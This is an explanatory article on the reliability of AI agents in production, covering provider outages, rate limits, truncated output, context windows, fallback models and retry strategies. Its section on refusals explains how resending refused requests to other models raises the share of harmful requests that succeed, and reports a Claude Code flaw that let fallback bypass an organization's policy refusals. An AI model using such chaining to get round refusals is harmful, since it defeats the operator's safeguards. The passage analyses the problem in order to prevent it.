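# Reliability hazards of AI agents in production: outages, rate limits, malformed output and full context windows

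## How an agent depends on a remote model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The model only takes in and produces text, so it cannot itself send an email or move money. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the actions and keeps a record of what has happened. The harness commonly runs on one company's machines, while a separate provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or a cloud service, runs the model in its data centres and answers requests over the internet.

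An agent in production, meaning one that does real work for customers, may send hundreds of these requests during a single job. The requests can fail in four ways. The provider's service can be down. It can be running but refuse the request because it lacks capacity or the customer has used up a quota. The answer can arrive malformed or incomplete. Or the conversation can exceed the amount of text the model can take in. With a chatbot, these failures mostly make someone wait, but an agent may be partway through a job and have already paid out money. Some of the rules that limit the agent's actions also reach the model over the same connection.

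### One turn of the loop

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The harness gives the model tools to look up an order, issue a refund and email the customer. The shop's instructions say that the agent may not refund more than $200 without a manager's approval or promise a customer money before the refund has gone through. A customer writes that an $85 lamp arrived in pieces.

The harness first builds a request containing the instructions, a definition of each tool (its name, purpose and arguments) and the whole history, which at this point is one complaint about a lamp. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same procedure for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex sends the entire history with every request so that the server does not have to store the conversation. The model receives only the current request, so an instruction missing from it has no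 effect on the answer.

Outages and refusals happen when the harness sends a request. A web server returns a three-digit status code to report how the request went, and Anthropic's *Claude API errors* lists separate codes for an internal failure (500), a timeout (504), a service-wide overload (529) and a customer over its limit (429). Sometimes no code comes back, and the harness waits until its own timer runs out. Either way, the harness has no tool call to run, and the lamp case makes no progress.

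If the request gets through, the provider converts the text into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates its answer one token at a time. The harness usually receives the answer as a stream while the model is still producing the rest. The stop reason, a field that records why the model stopped, arrives near the end of the stream. In Anthropic's interface, according to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, this field is empty in the first event of the stream and filled in by a later one. Until then, the harness has only part of the response. The connection can drop at that stage, or the server can send an error after it has already reported success with status 200. Either failure can leave the harness with broken or incomplete output, the third hazard.

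Anthropic's interface has seven stop reasons:

| Stop reason | Meaning | In the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| `end_turn` | The model finished its answer | The case is closed, or the agent has a question for the customer |
| `tool_use` | The answer contains a tool call | The harness looks up the order, pays the refund or sends the email |
| `max_tokens` | The answer reached the output limit in the request | An email may stop in mid-sentence, or a refund call may lack its amount |
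| `model_context_window_exceeded` | The answer used up the room left in the context window | Similar damage, but a higher output limit will not help |
| `pause_turn` | A tool loop on the provider's own servers reached its limit of rounds | The harness sends the conversation back and the model continues |
| `refusal` | The model or a safety classifier declined the request | The harness tries another model or hands the case to staff |
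| `stop_sequence` | The model produced a string that the harness had named as a stopping point | Normally what the developer intended |

All seven arrive in a response with a successful status code, so a harness that checks only that code will not detect a truncated email.

Suppose the stop reason is `tool_use` and the response contains a request to refund $85 on the lamp order. The model has only requested this. As Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it, "The model never runs anything on its own." The harness parses the request, checks it against whatever rules the shop has set, and then calls the payment service. The refund is a side effect, a lasting change outside the agent, and a later error does not undo it. (The payment service may also fail to answer, which leaves the harness unsure whether the money has moved; an idempotency key, an identifier by which the service recognises a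 repeated request, is one remedy.)

The harness then adds the tool call and its result to the history and sends the full history to the model again. The model responds by calling the email tool. Its next response is plain text with no tool call, which ends the loop. Including the order look-up at the start, the lamp request took four model calls.

Every round makes the next request longer. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take into account in one request, and Bolin points out that input and output share it. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the request after the 200th round carries 200,000 tokens of history. By then the harness will have sent about 20 million tokens of history, since the total grows with the square of the number of rounds. The fourth hazard, a full window, therefore builds up over the whole job, and long tool results such as a complete order record speed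 it up. Harnesses usually respond with compaction, which replaces older history with a summary.

### Transient and persistent, loud and silent

A transient fault goes away by itself, so the same request succeeds if sent again a little later, while a persistent fault stays until somebody changes the request, the account or the software. An overloaded server is normally a transient fault. A request too long for the context window is a persistent one, since it would fail in the same way if sent again unchanged. Anthropic notes that its coding agent, Claude Code, responds by first reducing the room it reserves for the answer, then compacting the history if that is not enough.

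The status code does not always identify the kind of fault. Anthropic's interface returns a 429 for an ordinary rate limit, which soon clears. It also returns a 429 when an organization has reached its monthly spending cap, but without the header that specifies how long to wait, and Anthropic warns that requests will keep failing until access resumes. A harness that retries every 429 could go on for days in the second case. Conversely, if a harness treats a ten-second overload as final and stops between the refund and the email, the customer receives the money without an explanation.

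A fault is loud when the harness receives or raises an error, and silent when the agent carries on with something missing. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) draws the same distinction between "signaled" and "unsignaled" failures. It uses "silent failure" differently, for a system that delivers no service at all. The paper also notes that the detecting mechanism can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or by missing a real loss of function.

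Whether a fault is loud depends a good deal on the harness. A short sample loop in Anthropic's guide to stop reasons runs the tools when the stop reason is `tool_use` and treats every other response as final. That is fine for illustration, but if a developer copied the loop into the refund agent without adding a check, the harness would close a case when the model ran out of output tokens. Adding one comparison to check for that stop reason would make the fault loud.

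Some silent faults also get past that check. The same guide describes empty responses that still carry the stop reason `end_turn`, typically just after a tool result. In the lamp case, the model could return an empty response right after the refund goes out. The loop would then end normally, and nobody would write to the customer.

For safety, the most worrying faults are both silent and persistent. If compaction drops the $200 limit from the history, every later request lacks it, and the provider returns no error because each request is valid.

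### Where the safety controls sit

The shop can put its $200 limit in several places, and they do not depend on the remote model to the same degree.

The easiest way to limit what an agent does is to add a sentence to its instructions. The sentence can cover any tool and any situation the operator can describe, but it works only if it reaches the model in each request and the model follows it. Codex partly relies on this method. Its harness places a message near the start of the input that describes which files the agent may write to and when it should ask the user for permission. A sandbox, which is a restricted environment, enforces these limits, although Bolin adds that it covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

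The harness enforces permission rules in code. A rule that rejects any refund above $200 works without the model and still applies after the instruction has dropped out of the conversation history. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide to the company's toolkit for building agents, covers lists of allowed and forbidden tools, as well as hooks, which are functions that run before a tool does and can block it. Hooks run in the application's own process, outside the context window. When a rule blocks a call, the model receives the rejection as the tool's result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

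Code can check an amount against a limit such as 200, but it is much worse at judging whether an email is insulting or whether a customer's story makes sense. Developers use classifiers for those judgments, often a second language model that reads the proposed action and returns a decision. The toolkit's "auto" mode uses a model classifier to approve or deny actions. Such a classifier is another remote model with its own context window. If it runs at the same provider as the agent, an outage that stops the agent may well stop the classifier too, and a smaller problem may stop only the classifier.

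Finally, the harness can leave the decision to a person, holding the refund until a manager approves it. This works without any model but requires a manager to be available. In the toolkit's default mode, a call that no rule covers goes to the developer's approval function, and the harness denies the call if the developer hasn't supplied one.

All of these except the sentence in the instructions are safety checks that review an action before it takes effect, and any of them may fail to produce a decision: the classifier times out, the hook crashes, or the manager is unavailable. A check fails open if it then lets the action through, and fails closed if it blocks it. Claude Code blocks an action or passes it to a human when its classifier cannot produce a decision, according to Anthropic's *Error reference*. Failing closed is usually the safe choice, but it can leave a job half finished. If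 a refund has gone through and the check on the email fails closed, the shop has refunded a customer without telling them. Avižienis and colleagues reserve the term "fail-safe" for a system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A check that fails closed meets that standard only where a half-finished job does little harm.

### How small failure rates add up

Four calls for one lamp leave little room for accidents. Now let the agent work through fifty complaints as a single task, at four model calls each, which makes 200 calls. Suppose that each call succeeds 99.5% of the time and that faults strike independently of one another. The chance that the whole task runs without a fault is

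0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

or 37%. More generally, if each of *n* calls fails with probability *p*, the chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Here *np* is 1, so the agent should expect one fault per task on average. To run 99% of such tasks without a fault, the shop would need a failure rate of about one call in 20,000.

Retrying failed calls seems to be a simple way to make a long task more reliable. If the harness repeats each failed call once, and the second attempt is independent of the first, a call is lost only when both attempts fail. The probability of that is 0.005 × 0.005, or one in 40,000. A 200-call task then succeeds about 99.5% of the time (0.999975²⁰⁰), as often as a single call does without retries.

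That result assumes that the harness detects every fault, since it retries only the faults it detects. If one fault in ten went undetected, then even if retries repaired all the others, 0.05% of calls would still go wrong. Only about 90% of tasks would be free of faults, and more retries would not fix the remaining 10%.

The calculation also assumes that the retry fails independently of the first attempt, which isn't true in an outage. Anthropic explains that a 529 error means the service is temporarily at capacity across all users, so a retry sent moments later meets the same shortage. If half of the retries fail, the share of clean tasks falls from 99.5% to about 61%. If every retry fails, the share returns to 37%.

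The 37% figure assumes that faults are spread evenly over the calls. If the whole 0.5% came as one continuous outage, it would last 3.6 hours in a 30-day month. An hour-long task that starts at a random moment would then have less than a 1% chance of overlapping the outage, so the average task would do far better than the first calculation suggested. But the few tasks that did overlap it could not recover by retrying for a few seconds. The outage would also stop every other agent that the shop runs on the same service, and any classifier that depends on it, at the same time.

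## Provider outages and switching to another model

Retrying does little good while the provider is down. If the refund agent has to finish its work during the outage, the harness has to send the request elsewhere, usually to a fallback model from the same provider or a different one. The fallback helps more if the two models don't tend to fail at the same time and the second can take over a half-finished job well.

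### What the harness sees

In most outages, some requests fail while others succeed, which providers often report as "elevated errors". The refund agent might look up the order, fail on the next call and succeed on the one after.

Most failures appear as server errors. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025) studied 156 serious incidents on a Microsoft platform that runs language models for customers. About 74% appeared as internal server errors (status 500), 10% as timeouts (408) and 9% as service-unavailable errors (503).

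Timeouts are harder to handle because the harness can't distinguish a slow answer from a lost one. Ranganathan and colleagues describe long requests for which the front end timed out and returned a 408, although the server behind it later finished the answer and reported success. The shop pays for an answer it never receives. When no status code arrives, the harness must rely on its own timer. A short timer cuts off a model that is still working on a hard case, but a long one keeps the customer waiting on a dead connection.

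Streaming eases this problem. Each arriving token shows that the connection is alive, so the harness can time the gap between tokens instead of the whole answer. After Microsoft adopted streaming and similar measures, one customer's share of requests ending in a 408 fell from 2.72% in February 2025 to 0.47% in March. The paper reports this only as an association and gives figures for that customer alone.

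Outages also vary in breadth. About 96% of the 156 incidents affected a single endpoint, the address at which a particular model answers requests. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) reports that one model, GPT-5.2, had problems in seven Azure cloud regions for about 20 hours in March 2026. A harness could have switched to a different model on the same service. That would probably not have worked on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic reported simultaneous errors across its Fable, Mythos, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), an independent log, recorded a duration of 78 minutes.

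### How often the services fail

Chu, Talluri and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services*, collected the outage and incident reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chatbot company Character.AI had published up to the end of August 2024. The figures are old, but they show how long incidents tend to last. The median incident lasted 1.23 hours on OpenAI's API, the interface that programs use, and 0.77 hours on Anthropic's. The averages were much longer, at 2.56 and 2.81 hours, because a few incidents lasted far longer than the rest. Across all their services, 6% of OpenAI's incidents and nearly 8% of Anthropic's lasted more than a day.

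An agent that can wait an hour will outlast roughly half of all incidents, but it can't know in advance whether an incident will end that soon, and the provider often can't either. On 10 April 2024, ChatGPT users began reporting problems at about 17:30 UTC. OpenAI announced an investigation at 17:56, found the cause at 20:39 and released a fix ten minutes later. Diagnosis took up nearly all of the three-hour incident, and a harness that relied on the status page would have detected the problem about 26 minutes late.

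Two studies from inside Microsoft give a better view of causes. Ranganathan and colleagues sorted by hand every incident from April to June 2025 in the two severity grades that they judged to affect customers. About 60% began in the inference engine, the software that loads a model and generates its answers, mostly as timeouts or exhausted resources. Another 20% came from infrastructure, such as faulty machines, and 16% from model configuration, mainly wrong or missing headers. Monitoring was enough for 48% of the incidents, while 28% needed an urgent change to code or settings. Engineers rerouted traffic in fewer than 5%. In May 2025, a quarter of the serious incidents took more than about 49 hours to bring under control.

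Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, covered June 2020 to February 2024 and compared incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with incidents in its other cloud services. They classified the causes of severe incidents by hand and found no dominant one: infrastructure led with 27%, followed by configuration with 25% and code bugs with 22%. About 20% of the severe incidents cleared up without intervention. Mitigation took about 1.7 times as long on average as in the other services. (Microsoft's policy kept the underlying counts out of the paper.)

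These studies matter to an agent mainly because they show that a provider can be failing while its own dashboards look normal. In Chen and colleagues' data, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other services. Ranganathan and colleagues found that monitors missed about 26%. Monitoring may have improved between the two studies, but the samples differ too much to show it, because Chen and colleagues counted incidents of all severities and nearly half of the services in their data were still in development or preview.

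Some of those failures produce no error, so the harness doesn't start a fallback. In 14.5% of the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues classified, the model ran and the service reported success, but the output was bad. Repeating the request may not help. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing fault that sent some requests to the wrong servers. The routing was "sticky", so a user's later requests were likely to reach the same wrong server. An agent making 200 calls could have had most of them sent there.

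The usual source for current reliability is the uptime percentage on each provider's status page. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* reported uptime of 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, over the 90 days to early September 2026. That is about 8 and 13 hours of downtime, respectively. The claude.ai figure is consistent with Anthropic's own status page, where uptime was 98.82% on 10 June, or more than 25 hours of downtime, and had risen to 99.36% by 26 August (Anthropic, 2026).

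Agents normally use the API, and its August uptime figure was 99.46%, which amounts to just under 12 hours of downtime. Notebookcheck reported 99.94% uptime for OpenAI's APIs, or 78 minutes of downtime.

These percentages leave a lot out. Chu and colleagues note that OpenAI counts a minute of partial outage as only 0.3 of a minute. OpenAI's page still showed 100% for Codex on 4 September, the day after a two-hour incident that affected four Codex components. Pingoru (2026), a monitoring site, counts the hours during which a provider has any incident open. It counted 365 such hours for claude.ai in June 2026, whereas the official figure implies about 14 hours of downtime over the 90 days to 26 August, which include all of June. An open incident may concern one model or one minor feature, so 365 hours greatly overstates downtime. A shop needs to know how often its own requests to its own model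 fail, which it can learn only from its own logs.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of one another, and users of Google's Gemini complained too. Grok is made by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which many reports call xAI. Accounts of the outages differ by 15 minutes on when ChatGPT's trouble started and by a few minutes on most other times.

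| Service | Start (UTC) | End (UTC) | Cause that the company gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 13:23 to 13:26 | 16:16 | None in its incident notes |
| Grok | 13:30 | about 17:07 | Outage at a Memphis data center |
| ChatGPT and Codex | 14:43 or 14:58 | 16:55 | "A routing error" |
| Gemini | Complaints from about 14:45 | Complaints until about 15:15 | Google listed no incident |

Grok's failure has the clearest explanation. SpaceXAI blamed an outage at its Memphis site and apologized to Grok's users and its "impacted compute partners", which it didn't name, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic had signed a deal earlier in the year to lease computing capacity from SpaceXAI, and Claude's main incident began within minutes of Grok's. A shared cause is therefore plausible, but when Engadget reported the story,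 Anthropic had not said whether Memphis was involved.

ChatGPT's outage is harder to fit in. It began more than an hour later, and an OpenAI spokesperson attributed it to the routing error, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Notebookcheck found no entry for that day in Microsoft's published history for Azure's East US region, where many people had suspected a failure. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on* likewise reported that early suspicions of a cloud or networking company "fell flat". The evidence for Gemini consists of user complaints and failures in other companies' software, which Info-Tech Research Group's *Overlapping AI Outages Expose an Enterprise Resilience Gap* relays from the news site Ars Technica.

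None of these accounts establishes a common cause. Info-Tech Research Group calls the events "overlapping outages, not one common outage", and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* also reports that the status pages don't show a shared cloud or network failure. The evidence supports at most a possible link between Grok and Claude.

### How much a second provider helps

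Suppose the shop uses Claude and falls back to ChatGPT, and the two services fail independently. The chance that both are down at a random moment is the product of their separate chances:

0.0036 × 0.006 ≈ 0.00002.

Over 90 days that comes to about 3 minutes. On 3 September, the two incidents overlapped for at least 78 minutes, from 14:58 to 16:16. Grok was also down throughout that period, so adding it as a third option would not have helped the shop.

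Both companies reported elevated errors, so many requests still succeeded. If 30% of requests had failed on each service, independently of each other, only 9% would have failed on both, equivalent to 7 minutes of complete failure. The 3 minutes is also a long-run average. Independent outages of two hours each would not overlap in most quarters, but roughly once in five years they would overlap for about an hour. A single bad day could therefore be chance and doesn't prove that the services share a weakness.

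Another reason to doubt that providers fail independently is that they depend on suppliers of their own. Anthropic traced its October 2025 outage to an error at an "upstream provider" that exposed a problem in its own systems, according to its *Claude.ai, Claude Code, API, and console are experiencing degraded service*. Notebookcheck found a similar notice from 28 August 2026 about a cloud provider. Outsiders usually can't tell which suppliers two AI companies share.

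Chu and colleagues also found more incidents on weekdays for both OpenAI and Anthropic, with a peak between 8:00 and 16:00 Pacific time. If every outage fell within those 40 weekday hours, the expected overlap would rise from 3 minutes to about 12, even if the providers shared no hardware.

Chu and colleagues observed no correlation between providers' outages, and they suggest using one provider as a backup for another. But in their data, Claude had outages on 29 days, and ChatGPT also had outages on 7 of those. Chance alone would give about 3, since ChatGPT had an outage on about 11% of all days. The weekday pattern explains part of the difference, the numbers are small, and two outages on the same day may not overlap, so the data aren't good evidence for or against a correlation.

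Even a small shared cause dominates the result. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the fractions of time for which the two services are down, and let *c* be the fraction for which a shared cause takes down both. If they otherwise fail independently, both are down for approximately

*c* + (*p*₁ − *c*)(*p*₂ − *c*).

If *c* is 78 minutes in 90 days, the total downtime is about 80 minutes, and only 2 of those come from coincidence. A fallback would still cut the shop's downtime from 13 hours to about 80 minutes, but the shop should plan for those 80 minutes, for example by holding new refund cases until the service returns.

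A second model from the same provider offers less protection. Nearly 72% of the Anthropic incidents that Chu and colleagues studied affected all three of its services, compared with 8% for OpenAI's four. Those figures cover services such as the API and the chat website, and don't show which models failed together. The afternoon incident on 3 September affected Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.6, so an agent that switched from one of them to another could have met the same errors. Anthropic didn't list Sonnet 5 in that incident, but it had failed separately for 19 minutes earlier in the day.

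### Switching in the middle of a job

Before switching models, the harness has to identify the type of error. A server error or a timeout points to a problem with the provider, so another model may well succeed. A 400 status normally means that the request itself is faulty, so a second model would probably reject it too. If the budget is exhausted, a person has to intervene.

Those rules work most of the time, but providers sometimes return the wrong code. In the GPT-5.2 incident of March 2026, Microsoft's customers received 400s and 429s because of a fault in Microsoft's platform. A harness that treated every 400 as proof of a bad request would have given up on valid requests. On 7 October 2026, Anthropic wrongly paused some organizations for having reached their spending limits, according to Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026). Their agents received refusals that looked permanent,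 but a short wait or a switch to another provider would have been enough. It helps to check whether the same kind of request succeeded a minute ago. If hundreds of unrelated requests start to return 400 at once, the fault is unlikely to be in the requests.

The harness must also avoid waiting on a dead service at every call. If each request hangs for 60 seconds before the harness tries the fallback model, a job of 200 calls spends 200 minutes waiting. A circuit breaker, which is code that tracks recent failures, prevents this. While the breaker is closed, requests go to the usual model. When too many fail, the breaker opens and the harness sends every request straight to the fallback model. After a set time, the breaker lets a trial request through to the usual model and closes again if it succeeds.

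Developers could have the breaker open after five failures in a row. If the service is completely down, the job would then lose five minutes instead of 200. But if only half of the requests fail, it takes 62 requests on average to get five failures in a row, and the agent keeps running into failures in the meantime. Opening the breaker based on the share of failures among the last twenty requests handles a partial outage better. The harness also needs a separate breaker for each model, since most incidents in Ranganathan and colleagues' data affected only one endpoint.

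Breakers also help the provider recover. Pingoru's *Azure Status Alert* (2026) reports that Microsoft's OpenAI service on Azure failed in multiple regions from 09:39 UTC on 29 May 2026. The service began to recover by 12:40 but then failed again. According to Microsoft's timeline, a surge of repeated requests had overloaded it. Microsoft ended the outage at 17:05, after moving the source of those requests to a separate cluster. An open breaker sends almost nothing to the failing service, and backoff reduces the load further by spacing out retries.

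Suppose the first model fails just after the refund for the lamp has gone through, and the conversation has to move to a fallback model. The harness already holds the full history, so it needs nothing from the failed provider. If part of a response arrived before the connection dropped, the harness discards it and asks the fallback model to respond from the same point. The history must include the refund call and its result, or the fallback model may issue the refund again.

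If the fallback comes from another company, the harness has to translate that record into the new provider's format. For example, Anthropic's interface represents a tool's arguments as a structured object, whereas OpenAI's uses a string of text that the harness must parse. The harness must also keep each result linked to the call that produced it, using the new provider's labelling rules. Providers may return a model's intermediate reasoning in an encrypted or signed form that a competitor's model cannot use, in which case the fallback model receives the record of the agent's $85 refund but not the reasoning behind it.

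The history may also be too long for the fallback model's context window. A history of 200,000 tokens can fit in one model's window but not another's, and the token count itself varies because models divide text into tokens differently. If the history doesn't fit, the harness has to summarize it during the switch, when the model that was doing the job is unavailable to write the summary. Developers can avoid this by choosing a fallback with at least as large a window, or by starting compaction early enough that the history always fits the smaller one.

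The harness could switch back as soon as the first model recovers, but every switch repeats these steps. During an intermittent outage, an agent might change models several times within one job. It is usually simpler to let the fallback model finish any job it has started and send only new jobs to the recovered model.

### Refusals and safety behaviour

Switching models doesn't change the rule in the shop's harness that blocks refunds above $200. But whether the agent follows the instruction not to promise a customer money before the refund has gone through now depends on a different model, which has different safety training and may be worse at following long instructions. Developers often choose a smaller or older model as the fallback because it is cheap or has spare capacity, and they may have tested the instructions only on the original model.

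Models also differ in what they refuse, so switching models during an outage can change which requests the shop's agent will handle. A more cautious fallback might refuse to continue with a customer's angry complaint and leave the refund without an explanatory email, while a less cautious one might carry out a request that the first model would have declined.

The risk grows if the harness treats refusals as another kind of failure and sends refused requests to the next model. Suppose the first model refuses 95% of a certain kind of harmful request and the second refuses 90%, independently. If the harness switches only during outages, 5% of these requests succeed in normal times and 10% while the first model is down. If it also switches after a refusal, the share that succeeds is

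0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.145,

or 14.5% at all times. That is worse than either model alone, and each model added to the chain makes it worse again. Real models tend to refuse many of the same requests, which would keep the figure lower, though never below that of the more permissive model.

Switching models after a refusal can be reasonable, because safety classifiers raise false alarms and a second model may correctly answer a harmless question that the first one's classifier blocked. Switching is much harder to justify when the refusal comes from a rule that the customer set on purpose. Claude Code had a flaw that allowed this. Until Anthropic changed the behavior, Claude Code could resend a request to a fallback model after an organization's policy check refused it, so a mechanism meant for outages could bypass the organization's decision.

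A harness can prevent this by handling refusals separately from faults. Server errors and timeouts open the circuit breaker and may lead to a switch to another model. A refusal by a policy check ends the attempt, even if another model is available. If the model itself refuses, the harness can switch models for harmless cases the developer has listed and send the rest to staff.

It is still unclear from this research how much an agent's behaviour changes after a switch. Ranganathan and colleagues show a higher share of successful requests after Microsoft moved traffic to another endpoint, but that share counts every answer that arrived, whatever its quality. Chu and colleagues recommend a second provider based only on outage dates. To measure the effect for the refund agent, a developer could interrupt a set of jobs right after the refund, then let the fallback model finish half of them and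 the original model the rest. The developer could then count duplicate refunds, missing emails and violated instructions in each group.

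## Rate limits, overload and retries

When a provider refuses a request for lack of capacity or quota, the harness can often wait and retry. The wait may be anywhere from three seconds to the rest of the month, and some refusals continue until the customer pays a bill.

### Which refusals waiting can cure

Harnesses easily confuse these refusals because most of them arrive with the same status code, 429. Anthropic's *Rate limits*, OpenAI's *Rate limits* and OpenAI's *Error codes* distinguish them by further fields in the response:

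| Refusal | Anthropic's API | OpenAI's API | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's rate limit | 429, usually with a waiting time | 429, sometimes with a waiting time | Seconds or minutes of waiting |
| Traffic rising too fast | 429, `ramp_limit_exceeded` | 429, `slow_down` | Waiting, then a slower increase |
| Overload | 529 | 503, `server_is_overloaded` | Waiting, for an unknown time |
| Provider's monthly cap | 429, `enforced_spend_limit_reached` | 429, `organization_usage_limit_exceeded` | A higher limit or, at Anthropic, the next month |
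| Customer's own spending limit | 400 | 429, `organization_spend_limit_exceeded` | A higher limit or the next reset |

An overload (529 error) affects all customers, but Anthropic tracks capacity separately for each model, so the harness may succeed immediately if it switches to a less busy one. After a rate-limit error (429), switching helps only if the new model has a separate limit. Anthropic applies a single limit to the combined traffic of Opus 4.5 to 4.8, so switching from Opus 4.8 to Opus 4.6 doesn't help. Opus 5.5 has a separate limit.

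Refusals caused by spending limits or an empty balance need different handling. When an organization reaches Anthropic's monthly cap, which is $500 on the lowest standard tier, the API refuses requests until midnight UTC on the first of the next month. If the organization has set itself a lower limit, the API responds with a 400 when the organization reaches it, the same code that normally signals a faulty request. A harness that reads only status codes could retry for weeks after reaching Anthropic's cap, or mistake the organization's own limit for a bug in its request. Waiting does not refill an empty prepaid balance, for which OpenAI has a separate 429 code, `credit_balance_exhausted`.

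Claude Code can also run on a subscription, which comes with a usage allowance for each session and another for each week. When either allowance runs out, the error message includes the time it resets. Both allowances cover all models, so switching models doesn't help, though some plans have an extra limit for Opus or Sonnet alone that leaves the other models available. A main agent can start many subagents to work on parts of a large job. According to Anthropic's *错误参考*, the Chinese edition of its error reference for Claude Code, one such burst can use up the whole week's allowance before the session allowance resets.

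### How a token bucket works

Anthropic limits requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute, and a customer can hit any of the three first. For Opus 5.5, the standard input limits run from 2 million tokens a minute on the lowest tier to 10 million on the highest. For Fable 5.2, they run from 500,000 to 4 million. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that much capacity. The limits apply to the whole organization, so a safety classifier that uses the same model or a colleague's experiment can slow down the refund agent. The shop can prevent some of this by giving each project a lower limit.

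Anthropic enforces the limits with the token bucket algorithm. Picture a bucket that holds at most *B* tokens and refills at a steady rate *r*. A request that costs *c* tokens goes through if the bucket holds at least *c*, and the server then subtracts *c*. Otherwise the server refuses it. If the level was *L* after the last successful request, then *t* minutes later it is

min(*B*, *L* + *rt*).

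Suppose the bucket holds 100,000 tokens, refills at 400,000 a minute and is full when the shop's agent starts twenty subagents, each of which immediately sends a request of 60,000 tokens. The first request leaves 40,000 tokens in the bucket, so the next one has to wait three seconds for the missing 20,000. That empties the bucket, and each further request needs nine seconds of refill. The last subagent gets through after

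(20 × 60,000 − 100,000) / 400,000 = 2.75 minutes.

The size of the bucket matters as much as the rate. A request of 120,000 tokens would never fit in this bucket, however long the harness waited, even though the limit is 400,000 tokens a minute. Anthropic warns that it might enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one request a second, so a short burst can fail even if the total for the minute is within the limit.

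When agents share a rate limit that is nearly used up, large requests are more likely to be rejected than small ones. A new agent's request for 10,000 tokens may go through while an older agent's request for 60,000 keeps failing. An agent's requests grow with its history, so it is most likely to get stuck near the end of a job, when it may already have taken actions such as issuing refunds.

A harness can avoid most of these refusals by spacing out its requests. Both providers return headers with the remaining allowance and the time at which it will be full again. The harness can send its next request once the bucket holds enough tokens to cover it, even if the bucket isn't full. In the example, a queue that released one request every nine seconds after the first two would serve all twenty subagents in the same 2.75 minutes with no refusals.

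OpenAI and Anthropic count output toward their rate limits differently. OpenAI counts a request's estimated size or the output limit set in it, whichever is larger. For output, Anthropic counts only the tokens the model generates. A developer who sets a very high output limit so that emails don't get cut off therefore uses up the quota faster at OpenAI.

### Why agents reach the limits sooner than chat users

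A person who chats with a model reads each answer and types a reply, so a minute or more may pass between requests. An agent sends its next request as soon as a tool returns a result, and each request repeats the history so far. Suppose a job starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions and adds 2,000 tokens per turn. Over 50 turns it sends

50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + … + 49) = 2,950,000

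input tokens, although the last request contains only 108,000. If the agent takes ten turns a minute, it sends 990,000 tokens in the final minute. One such agent would exceed the lowest limit for Fable 5.2, and three would exceed the lowest limit for Opus 5.5. A chat of the same length with one message a minute would never send more than 108,000 tokens in a minute.

Prompt caching can greatly reduce the number of tokens that count towards the limit. If a request begins with the same text as a recent one, the provider can reuse the processing it has already done. Anthropic doesn't count tokens read from the cache towards the input limit, but it does count tokens written to it. If every turn reused the entire earlier history, the 50-turn job would count as 108,000 tokens instead of 2.95 million. OpenAI's guide to rate limits mentions no such exemption.

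The saving depends on each request starting with the same text. A harness that puts the current time at the top of the instructions loses the saving on everything after that timestamp.

Switching to a fallback model also loses the cached context, because each model has its own cache. Suppose twenty agents are on their last turn when their usual model fails. Together they would have sent that model about 40,000 uncached tokens, but the fallback model receives 2.16 million, which is more than the lowest tier's per-minute limit for Opus 5.5.

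The switch may also fail at a lower level of traffic. Anthropic's ramp limit lets an organization exceed its highest recent usage of a model by only a set step each minute, so a fallback model that the shop rarely uses starts an outage with a low limit. OpenAI advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to add no more than 50% every 15 minutes. Growing from one million to five million takes four increases, or about an hour. The shop can prepare by sending some of its ordinary traffic to the fallback model every day. During an outage, it can move jobs over a few at a time, starting with those that have already paid out money.

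### Backoff and jitter

With exponential backoff, the harness waits briefly after the first failure and doubles the wait after each further failure. The first retries are quick, in case the problem has already gone away, and later ones put less load on the service.

Doubling the wait works badly on its own when many clients fail at the same moment. If the twenty subagents from the earlier example each wait one second, then two, then four, and so on, they all retry together. After one second, the bucket is still too low for any of them, and at three seconds one gets through. At most one gets through in each later round, because even a full bucket of 100,000 tokens can't cover two requests of 60,000. Between rounds the bucket fills up, and the rest of the refill is lost. After ten retries, which take 17 minutes, nine subagents have succeeded and eleven have given up, whereas the queue would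 have finished in under three minutes.

Jitter is a random element in the waiting time that spreads the clients out. In a common version, the harness picks a random time between zero and

min(*M*, *d* × 2ᵏ),

where *d* is the first delay, *k* is the number of retries so far and *M* is the longest wait the developer allows. The subagents then arrive at different moments and use the refill as it comes in.

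If the response specifies a waiting time, the harness should wait at least that long. OpenAI recommends adding a small random delay so that clients given the same waiting time don't all retry in the same second. It also recommends that a harness set the request aside, instead of retrying early, if the required wait is longer than the harness supports. Failed requests count towards OpenAI's per-minute limit, so with a limit of 60 requests a minute, a harness that retried every second would use its entire allowance on requests that are refused.

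### When retries keep an overload going

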